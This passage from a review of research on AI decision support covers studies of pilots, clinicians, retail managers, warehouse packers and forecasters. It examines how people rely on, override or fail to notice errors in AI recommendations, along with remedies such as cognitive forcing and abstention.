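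A display that recommends nothing can still steer people by what it emphasizes. Continuous support marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the plain table mostly dismissed the wet runway as a concern in a few words, but several of those who saw it in red admitted that the color put them off, although they knew that the runway was safe.

Zhang and colleagues explain the decision times using what pilots said as they reasoned aloud. Pilots who had followed the surrounding airports during the flight often had a plan before the passenger fell ill. For six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support, the recommendation confirmed a choice they had already made. Pilots with recommendations alone started from the recommended airport and had to check it from scratch, which used up the time they had saved by not searching. The theory of checking predicts this result when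 a proper check takes nearly as long as working out the answer.

However, the timing started only when the emergency began, so it excluded the time pilots spent studying airports earlier in the flight. Continuous support may therefore have moved effort to a quieter period more than it reduced it. That could still be valuable, because a pilot has attention to spare while cruising and little after an engine failure. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure workload, so the total effort is unknown. The benefit also shrank when something interrupted the pilots' preparation. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft moved so far in that time that they had to look at the airports again.

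Of the 32 pilots, 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said that the greatest benefit was having all the information in one place, which even the plain table provided. Some pilots tested a recommendation by editing the criteria. They relaxed a limit that they considered unimportant and checked whether their preferred airport moved up. One pilot reconsidered his choice because he couldn't get the system to recommend it. Being able to edit the criteria gives people an alternative to accepting or overriding a recommendation.

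### Emergency doctors with and without a recommendation

The pilot study suggests that a recommendation is most useful to people who have already formed a view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also tested late recommendations, but these came late because the system can't give sound advice until it has the patient's examination findings. The system supports teams that treat badly injured children.

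Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians when designing the display. Seventeen wanted the system to recommend treatments, and 15 wanted it to show the probability that the patient needed a treatment. In interviews, some physicians said a risk level was hard to use without a recommendation. One imagined seeing "medium risk" and asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others worried about the legal consequences if they overruled the system and something went wrong.

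In the experiment, 35 doctors and other clinicians from six health systems each judged 12 cases, which were based on real patients and deliberately chosen to be borderline. A recorded voice described the patient for about a minute and a half, and the clinician decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. A countdown gave clinicians 30 seconds after the recording ended. Each clinician worked on three cases without support, three with a display that organised the information and highlighted abnormal signs, and six with the same display plus recommendations. The recommendations appeared when the recording ended, and a quarter of them were wrong. A technical problem ruled out one clinician's answers, leaving 816 decisions.

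Clinicians were more likely to be right with information and recommendations than without support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Accuracy rose from about 56% to somewhere between 64% and 68%. Accuracy with information alone fell in between and did not differ significantly from accuracy with no support (odds ratio 1.26) or with information and recommendations (1.44).

The experiment shows that the whole package was better than nothing, but it was too small to separate the effects of the recommendation and the display, so it does not establish that the recommendations helped. In a third of the decisions in the group with recommendations, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

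The recommendations that arrived in time changed few answers. In the 203 decisions where clinicians saw a correct recommendation, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times. In the 71 decisions where they saw a wrong recommendation, they abandoned a right answer only twice. Experts who had already made up their minds were therefore rarely misled, but they usually kept their wrong answers. Their accuracy stayed below the system's 75%, so, as in the lending study, there was no complementarity.

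Many clinicians used the recommendation as a prompt to think again. One emergency physician said this was useful even when the AI was wrong, because it made him stop. But a surgeon found it "discomfiting" to see advice that differed from his own decision. Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve ignored them. One surgical resident thought a junior doctor might be afraid to go against the system in a real emergency, where colleagues would also see the screen.

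The best time to show a recommendation is hard to determine in this kind of work. Clinicians gave about half of their first answers before they heard any findings from the physical examination. A recommendation at that point could stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but it would be less accurate because the system would have less information. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which non-clinicians under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when advice came before their first decision rather than after it. Holding advice back until people have formed a view may therefore protect their judgement but lose some of the speed that recommendations are supposed to provide.

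Neither kind of support changed how long clinicians took to decide. Clinicians ranked both as more effective than working without support, but their efficiency rankings showed no significant difference between any two of the three arrangements. Mastrianni and colleagues didn't ask for workload ratings, and a countdown ended every case within about two minutes, which left little time to save.

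## Wrong recommendations and long use: vigilance, effort and skill

In the transfusion experiment, the system that clinicians used was wrong a quarter of the time throughout. At work, a system may run well for months and then get worse, perhaps because a sensor fails or conditions drift from those in its training data. Many policies, including the European Union's AI Act, rely on human oversight to limit the damage. In an account from Harvard's engineering school, computer scientist Zana Buçinca points out that such policies are based on the implicit assumption that adding a person will reduce errors.

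### A system that gets worse without warning

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this assumption with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were in fact final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from a simulated AI system. (The advice was a diagnosis, not a treatment, so it belongs to the analysis stage of automation.)

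The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation tests. Its advice was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the advice before they listened. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

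Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of it, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The advice seems to have caused the drop. In the group that classified each sound first, accuracy before seeing the advice didn't change significantly from block to block (p = 0.44), so harder sounds or fatigue are unlikely explanations. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

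Such a decline is hard to notice because someone who never learns the right answers can only compare the advice with her own view. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor alone is right about 80% of the sounds and that her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She will disagree with a system that is right 90% of the time on about 26% of the sounds, and with one that is right 60% of the time on about 44%. In a block of ten sounds, she would expect four or five disagreements instead of two or three, and in each one either she or the system could be wrong.

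In the group that classified first, participants' confidence in their own answers fell before they saw the advice, although those answers were no less accurate. They seem to have doubted their own judgement more than the system, which Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute to the claim of 96% accuracy.

A dispatcher can usually find out the next morning whether the roads froze, but she would need many nights to tell a failing system from bad luck.

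Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person with a system should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, when the system worked well, participants with advice were less accurate than the system (81% against 90%). In the later blocks, when the system was failing, they were more accurate than the system but less accurate than people were before seeing its advice.

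In the experiment, the AI failed completely within only 40 cases. Real failures are often subtler and harder to spot, but doctors normally have a patient in front of them and other information to draw on. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the monitoring, because they can track shifts across many cases with tools that a busy doctor doesn't have. The same arrangement would suit road crews. An analyst who compared the forecasts for fifty towns with the temperatures that followed could find a faulty sensor long before any single dispatcher suspected it.

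### People and AI against the better of the two

Participants did worse than a good system in the first block, which is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and people using the system. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

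In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published in *AutoAnalysis* an update to their earlier analysis, covering experiments with generative AI. Hardly any studies appear in both analyses.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | Mostly older, non-generative AI | Generative AI |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 come from experiments that also tested the AI alone |
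| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both analyses found that AI usually helps people, but that the combination usually does not outperform the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the shortfall was slightly larger for decision tasks (−0.27), in which people chose among a fixed set of options, as they do with recommendations.

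The 2024 averages depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when people beat the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI beat people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an AI system that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, which was still worse than the system alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system.

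Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. A simpler contributing reason may be that, if the AI is much better than the person, nearly every override replaces a better answer with a worse one. Part of the shortfall may also come from the comparison itself, because the better of two scores in the same experiment tends to be inflated by chance.

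A town has a case for letting its system decide instead of its dispatchers only if it knows the system is better and the system stays better. The heart-sound experiment shows how a person can stay involved in decisions without noticing that the system is no longer better.

The update provides less evidence about operations than its size suggests. It excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the road-salting aid and the classical stock-ordering rule would not have qualified. It also pools gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. They also found signs that small studies with large gains over unaided people may be overrepresented.

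One of its exploratory results, which deserves a proper test, is that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two). The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, which found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. In the salting example, the system might decide alone on nights when one option is clearly cheapest and leave the close decisions to the dispatcher. She would have fewer recommendations to judge, but she would see only difficult nights.

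### Forming a view before seeing the advice

A common remedy for over-reliance is cognitive forcing, which means designing the system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. For example, the system can show its advice only after people have made their own decision, or only on request. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people least liked the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people with a high "need for cognition", the psychological term for how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

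The heart-sound experiment was a harder test of one of these designs, and the design didn't help. Across all four blocks, the group that classified first was about as accurate as the group that saw the advice first. In the last block it was less accurate (52% against 65%), though that gap alone could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 in a simple test on the published averages and spreads). The difference in how the two groups' accuracy changed over the four blocks was significant (p = 0.037), but it went against the researchers' prediction.

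The design of the last block helps to explain why deciding first didn't protect people. There were two possible answers and the advice was always wrong, so it contradicted every correct first answer and matched every wrong one. Changing an answer to follow the advice could only turn a right answer into a wrong one. Confidence may have dropped because people who had just committed to the right answer repeatedly saw the advice contradict it.

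The two studies used different people, tasks and patterns of error, so the later one doesn't refute the earlier one. Together they suggest that deciding first may help against occasional errors but can't be relied on when a system breaks down. The transfusion experiment fits this, because occasional wrong advice rarely misled clinicians who had already answered.

Cognitive forcing also takes more effort, because the dispatcher does all of her old work and then has to consider the system's choice. However, Schlicker and colleagues note that the regular practice may preserve people's skills. An organisation could limit the extra work by requiring a first answer on only a sample of decisions, such as those made on one night in ten. It could also use those answers to track how accurate its staff are without help.

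### Withholding some of the advice

Another remedy is to give advice less often. A system can withhold advice when its confidence is low or when the advice is predicted to add nothing, which researchers call abstention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to abstention, in one of the few experiments that also examined the burden of handling advice.

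Their 455 online participants made eight decisions about money, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they hadn't chosen. At the end, participants answered three questions about how mentally demanding they found the tasks.

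The researchers classed the 115 people with the highest ratings of their own financial skills as experts.

| | Advice every time | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the last two pieces of advice | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |
| Burden reported by self-rated experts (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Burden reported by everyone else (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Withholding advice lowered the burden that self-rated experts reported by about a fifth and made no difference to the burden others reported. It also made self-rated experts more willing to accept later advice, while acceptance among everyone else fell slightly but not significantly. People's responses to withheld advice depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual skill, measured by their accuracy before seeing advice, did not predict those responses.

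This fits the theory that a recommendation can add work for someone who already has a view, because she has to reconcile the two. When one recommendation is missing, someone who finds the decision itself hard doesn't have to judge the advice but has to solve the whole problem herself, so the two effects on her workload may cancel out.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that experts accepted more advice because their burden was lower, but their figures support this only in part. They estimate that the change in burden raised experts' acceptance by about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total rise of about 15. They found almost no remaining direct effect of abstention, but their model assumed that this effect was the same for everyone, so a positive effect among experts and a negative one among non-experts could have largely cancelled out. They also measured burden after the last decision, so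 rejecting the advice may have led people to rate the task as more demanding.

The group with constant advice also had a slightly odd experience. On the two decisions where others got no advice, these participants got a recommendation to switch to the other good option, even if they had already picked a good one. Wolczynski and colleagues chose this deliberately, because needless advice is what a good abstention rule would remove. It means that the experiment compared silence with advice that was often pointless, and the saving might be smaller if the withheld advice would have been useful. (They did check whether the number of disagreements predicted later rejection, and it didn't.)

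All of the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors. The system also withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. A real system that abstained when unsure would withhold advice on the hardest cases. The dispatcher would get help on nights when the answer was obvious, but not when the chance of freezing was close to the threshold. She would receive fewer recommendations but still have to make the most demanding decisions herself.

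### Choosing the kind of help for each decision

A system could learn which kind of help works best for each person and question, rather than only choosing whether to give advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward.

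Participants read about a fictional person and chose which of two forms of exercise would suit them better. The system could offer four kinds of help:

- none
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation and explanation that appeared only on request

The researchers first had 142 people answer 33 questions each and varied the help largely at random on 24 of them. The program used the results to estimate how well each kind of help worked in each situation. A situation was a combination of the health concept behind the question, the person's need for cognition, initial test score and record so far on that concept, and whether the AI's answer was right. That makes 64 situations and 256 combinations of situation and help, with an average of only about 13 recorded decisions per combination.

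The reward that the program tried to maximise was

(1 − λ) × (right answer now) + λ × (right answer later, without help)

where λ sets how much learning counts. With λ = 0 the program cared only about accuracy on the current question, and with λ = 1 only about what people had learned when it tested them without help.

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the resulting systems on new groups of 316 and 964 people. In both experiments, people with the accuracy version were significantly more accurate than people with any other kind of support, including a recommendation and explanation on every question. According to Harvard SEAS, people with the accuracy version also did better in many cases than either people or the AI alone.

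An important limit on this result is that the program was told whether the AI was right on each question. Buçinca and colleagues did this to keep the experiment clean, and they acknowledge that it isn't realistic. A real system has only an estimate of its own uncertainty. With only two exercises to choose from, a program told that the AI's answer was wrong could simply recommend the other one.

In a hypothetical case, the AI is right 75% of the time, people follow its advice 90% of the time when it is right, and they answer 60% of the remaining questions correctly on their own. If a program showed advice only when it was right, people would average 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5% correct, compared with 75% for the AI alone. That gain disappears if the program can't tell which advice is wrong. The experiments show that people benefit when a system offers the right kind of help at the right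 time, but they don't show that a system in use could tell when that is.

The learning version did less well. People who used it learned significantly more than people with the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they had a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues think this is partly because few techniques are known to help people learn, so the program had few good options to choose from.

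Their data also show a weakness of giving advice only on request. People with a high need for cognition were more than twice as eager to ask for it as those with a low need for cognition, who rarely did. A control-room screen with a "show recommendation" button might therefore work as a recommendation system for some operators and as a plain forecast for others. Differences in their workload would then depend as much on the operators as on the screen.

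### How reliance changes with repetition

Each of these remedies came from experiments that lasted minutes or hours. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether the decisions were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the system changed from one decision to the next. Such short studies mostly show how people treat a system they have just started using.

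Feedback may affect how well people perform with AI. People using AI did slightly better than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, when they received feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The difference was larger in studies that also explained the AI's advice, where the average was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. One interpretation is that explanations become useful once people have seen which ones go with right answers. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could account for the results, and only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations.

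In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had decision-by-decision data, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about its quality. They also note that noisy or late feedback can prevent learning, and much operational feedback is noisy or late. A buyer may not learn for months whether an order was too large, and by then a promotion or a late delivery may have made it hard to tell. Even the road-salting students, who learned the temperature after every decision, ignored much of the good advice they received.

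Without useful feedback, reliance can move in either direction. In experiments with an AI assistant, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola found that people who had been getting direct answers later relied more on its errors. This fits the usual worry about long use, that people stop checking after a run of good recommendations. The theory of checking predicts the same as long as the system seems reliable.

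Self-rated experts in the abstention experiment showed the opposite pattern. Among those who got advice every time, the share who accepted it when their own first answer was wrong fell from 57% early on to 41% later (p = 0.08), though all of the advice was good. Among experts who had sometimes received no advice, the share rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 decisions. If the pattern is real, constant recommendations may make the people best placed to notice errors lose patience and start to ignore good advice as well.

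Some evidence from hospitals fits this. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) in which radiologists in two of three departments found engaging with AI tools' results so burdensome that they stopped using them in their final judgements. Ancker and colleagues (2017) similarly found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts from decision-support software when they received many. These professionals reduced their burden by ignoring the advice, rather than finding it easier to handle with practice.

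Logged adherence would distinguish these two outcomes, since it would rise in one case and fall in the other. Reported workload might not, because people who accept all the advice and people who ignore it all avoid the effort of judging it, and both might report a low workload.

### Skills after months with AI

People who rely on a system's answers may also get less practice at finding their own. According to earlier research that Buçinca and colleagues review, people who get a recommendation with an explanation don't seem to learn from it in passing, and may even become wrongly confident that they could do similar tasks alone. People who got only the explanation and had to decide for themselves did learn, but Buçinca and colleagues know of just one study that validated this explanation-only technique.

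If the finding holds up, it favors forecasts, because a dispatcher who has only a forecast must practise making the whole decision every night. She might learn as much from a recommendation if she asked herself each time why the system made it, but the system doesn't require her to.

The best-known evidence on skill after routine use comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied clinics in Poland that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. Doctors then used the tool in some colonoscopies and not in others. In those done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the tool arrived to 22.4% afterward.

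A drop of six percentage points within months would be serious, and the theory predicts such a drop if doctors rely on the tool and lose the habit of searching for themselves. But the study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted the tool, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. For example, the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier, since the number of examinations rose from about 800 in the first period to nearly 1,400 in the second.

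Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the rate without AI before the tool arrived and gives a further reason for caution. If doctors had only lost unaided skill, they should have found adenomas with the tool at least as often as they did before it arrived, unless the tool was worse than the skill it replaced. A general change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI.

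The tool highlighted possible growths without recommending what to do about them, so the study can't show whether recommended actions would erode skills faster than information does. The heart-sound experiment found no decline in unaided accuracy, but 40 sounds in one sitting are far too few for a skill to fade.

If people's skills declined, they would be less able to take over when a system broke down, and checking would be less worthwhile. Requiring them to make decisions unaided from time to time could slow the decline, but would reduce the effort saved.

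### Burden after weeks of use

The claim that recommendations make deciding easier over time needs evidence from long-term users. Schlicker and colleagues tested people in one sitting, the abstention experiment took about 15 minutes, and Buçinca and colleagues had participants answer a few dozen questions. The endoscopy study covered months but counted adenomas and did not measure workload. None of these studies followed the same workers for weeks or months and compared their workload with and without recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues say in their update that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects longer-term outcomes such as learning and skill retention.

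Results from short sessions may not hold over long use, because practice can change the comparison. In an invented example, a dispatcher who has only a forecast takes two minutes to choose which roads to salt in her first week and 40 seconds by the end of the winter. With a recommendation, she takes one minute in the first week, so an experiment at that point would find that recommendations halve the time. If she still checks every recommendation at the end of the winter and still takes a minute, the recommendation now adds 20 seconds a night. If she has stopped checking, she takes ten seconds and appears to save 30.

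Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning similar workers to receive either a forecast alone or the same forecast with recommendations. They would measure workload by ratings, decision times and a second task in the first week and again after several months. At each point, they would also record how workers handled wrong advice, using natural errors or harmless planted test cases. They could then switch the recommendations off for a day and measure how hard the workers found it to choose without them.

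## Field evidence from shops, warehouses and demand planning

Companies rarely run an experiment like that, but they log what their systems recommended and what people did, and a few have let researchers randomise part of the process. People often reject advice on pricing and stocking. In studies of three retailers, staff overrode between 39% and 71% of recommendations. An override is a sign of under-reliance only if the recommendation was right, and a company's records alone can't show that. With that caveat, under-reliance looks as common in shops as over-reliance is in simulators.

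### What an override record leaves out

A typical record contains the recommended price, the price the manager chose and the sales that followed, but it can't include the sales that a rejected recommendation would have brought.

In an invented example, a manager accepts the recommended price for 60 products, which earn an average of $100 each, and changes it for 40, which earn an average of $80 each. The changed products earned less, but the log can't show whether her changes lost money because it doesn't record what those products would have earned at the recommended price. If she stepped in only where a product was selling badly, they might have earned $60 each, in which case she added $20 to each. They might also have earned $110 each, in which case she lost $30 on each.

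Accepted recommendations are no easier to interpret, since the manager may have planned to charge that price anyway. If she accepts a bad recommendation, the log records that she followed it, and the poor result looks like weak demand. Over-reliance is therefore very hard to detect in company data, which may partly explain why field researchers write mostly about overrides.

The way around this is to let people make their overrides as usual, and then apply only some of them, chosen at random.

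### Blocking overrides at random

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, compared merchants' decisions with a data-driven tool's advice at a retailer of replacement car parts. The tool flagged parts for removal from certain stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each part, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The 71% override rate that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite appears to come from this experiment. Merchants who overrode most of the tool's advice and reduced profitability by doing so were, on average, relying on it too little.

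The average combines two opposite effects. Overrides raised profitability for parts whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining parts. This makes sense because a tool that learns from past sales will tend to underestimate demand for a part whose sales have not yet peaked.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Every week, a model forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks the discount that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. That discount takes effect unless a category manager, a specialist in, say, men's outdoor sportswear, sets a deeper one. Managers did this for about 7% of prices, always setting the same discount in every country,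 whereas the optimiser could vary it by country.

In both experiments, the company ignored managers' discounts for randomly chosen groups of products. To limit risk, the first experiment included only the half of overrides that the company's own model predicted would do worst. The second covered the whole assortment. The table shows how blocking the discounts affected those products.

| | First experiment: least promising half of overrides | Second experiment: all overrides |
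|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% figure is less dramatic than it looks because profit at the managers' prices was small to begin with, and some of these products were losing money. Still, blocking the least promising overrides clearly increased profit, while blocking all of them did not and greatly reduced revenue. Someone judging the managers by revenue would therefore defend overrides that someone judging them by profit would want to stop.

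The second experiment also showed that overrides can be sorted in advance. Huelden and colleagues split them by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the optimiser's. Blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though not significantly.

The company's model could rate a manager's price highly even when the optimiser had chosen a different one. Huelden and colleagues explain that the optimiser works within safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change, that managers can exceed. Some of the managers' value may therefore have come from their authority to make a big cut, and not only from knowing more about fashion.

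Each experiment lasted about two weeks, which is a short time to judge a discount. Zalando sold far fewer of these items at the higher prices, and the leftover stock may have needed bigger discounts later in the season. Managers often discount products because they have too much stock, so their decisions might have looked better in a longer experiment.

Taking a choice away from managers can also make results worse. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The researchers also tested a form of advice to analysts by attaching suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage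 points.

### Changing the instructions to suit the packer

Warehouse packers depart from their instructions much less often than shop managers do. At the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

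They distinguish two reasons why packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In "information deviations", the packer knows something that the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In "complexity deviations", the packer can't carry out the instructions exactly or doesn't want to. An algorithm designed to minimise wasted space may specify an arrangement that fits in theory but is fiddly to reproduce by hand. In slides that summarise the research, Imdahl reports that about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box and that switching lengthened packing time by about 50%.

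Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages beforehand. This applies the adherence-aware recommendations described in the theory section. In a large experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm, the new one reduced the rate of switching to larger boxes among the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut their average packing time by 4.5%.

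Workers followed the new instructions more often because these were closer to what they would have done anyway, so nobody had to persuade them to trust the algorithm more. The experiment is one of the few in this area to measure working time directly rather than rely on opinions of the tool. The 4.5% saving applies only to the targeted packages, so the saving across the whole warehouse would be smaller.

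### How much human input a demand forecast needs

There is more room for disagreement about who is right in demand planning than in packing at Alibaba, because planners have to estimate future demand, while packers can see the products. Planners' systems produce forecasts, not recommended actions, but overriding a forecast raises the same questions.

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at a consumer-goods company that forecast weekly demand for the 1,888 products it sold through a large Chinese online retailer. The process had six steps, such as estimating the retailer's share of demand in each region and deciding how much weight to give the retailer's own forecast. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. For some products, an AI system did all six steps.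 For others, the company's 15 forecasters could adjust two main steps, and for the rest they could adjust all six.

The table gives the average forecast error in the last of the 50 weeks, and lower figures are better. Products count as new for six months after launch.

| Product and forecast | System alone | Human input at two steps | Human input at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, two weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
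| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, two weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

The two-week figures are errors as a share of actual demand, so 0.50 means the forecast missed by half. Revilla and colleagues describe the 13-week measure as a ratio of forecast to actual demand, so a perfect score would be 1 instead of 0. Even on that reading, input at all six steps was the best arrangement for established products and the worst for new ones.

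Revilla and colleagues conclude that human input helps most with established products and long horizons, and least with new products and short horizons. People who know a product can spot an odd change in a long sales history, but they tend to see false patterns in a short one. The table only partly supports this conclusion. For new products, moderate human input made no significant difference, and only input at every step did harm. For established products forecast two weeks ahead, moderate input was better than either extreme.

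The result has some weak points. The last week fell in April 2020, when the pandemic may have disrupted demand. About a quarter of the products were new, so the group with human input at every step probably contained only about 70 new products. The researchers made this group the smallest, capping it at 269 products, because taking part in all six steps gave the forecasters extra work. If the company had used this arrangement for all 1,888 products, the same 15 people would have had about seven times as many to examine and might have examined them less well.

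### Habit in a fashion chain

The best-documented case of managers ignoring a recommendation comes from company records at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied Zara's clearance sales, for which a system forecast demand each week and recommended prices that would bring in the most revenue. One manager for each country made the final decision. Zara expected managers to use the system willingly because it had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries, and their bonuses rose with revenue.

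In the winter sales of 2010, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the price recommendations, compared with 46.4% for managers who worked for franchises. Most overrides set a lower price than recommended. The typical recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the typical manager cut it by about 20%.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this to an old rule of thumb. Before the system arrived, managers cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. This clears the shelves but can reduce revenue, because selling fewer items at a higher price sometimes brings in more, even with some left over. The records fit this explanation. For each extra week that the stock was likely to last, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the recommended price, and the prices they set were further from it.

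Habit is a plausible cause, but the same pattern would appear if managers had good reasons to worry about unsold stock, such as a store with nowhere to put it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say that they can't observe what price a manager would have set without advice. The pilot suggests that the recommendations were better on average, but it doesn't show that each override was a mistake.

Zara then changed the managers' screens twice. The first change showed the revenue measure that the system was maximising, and it had no clear effect. A year later, the company added each manager's result for the same week of the previous year, so that managers could tell whether their current figure was good. After that, adherence rose by about 9.5 points more among franchise managers than among the others, which brought the two groups roughly level.

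Both groups got the new screens at the same time, so the comparison is between managers whom Zara expected the change to affect and managers who had helped to design it, and they weren't randomly assigned. Franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations before the second change raised their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed the most lowered theirs by 4.7. The screen may have helped the sceptics most. But groups selected for unusually low or high scores tend to move back towards the average anyway, so part of the pattern could be chance.

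### Private knowledge and pressure from store owners

Local staff often know things that a system doesn't. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, an item in an e-commerce newsletter, some Amazon managers bypassed staffing recommendations because the software lacked context. They said it recommended staff cuts after a brief dip in packages. The newsletter also quotes an Amazon planning document that calls enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". This is second-hand evidence from people with a complaint, and it doesn't show how often the managers were right. If Amazon enforces the recommendations, its adherence figures will rise, but the increase won't show whether the recommendations have improved.

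In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, the accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe a study of another set of records, from a retailer of automotive parts, that tried to score managers' overrides of a model. The retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average store has room for about 25,000. The model recommends which ones to stock in each store, and a handful of managers can override it.

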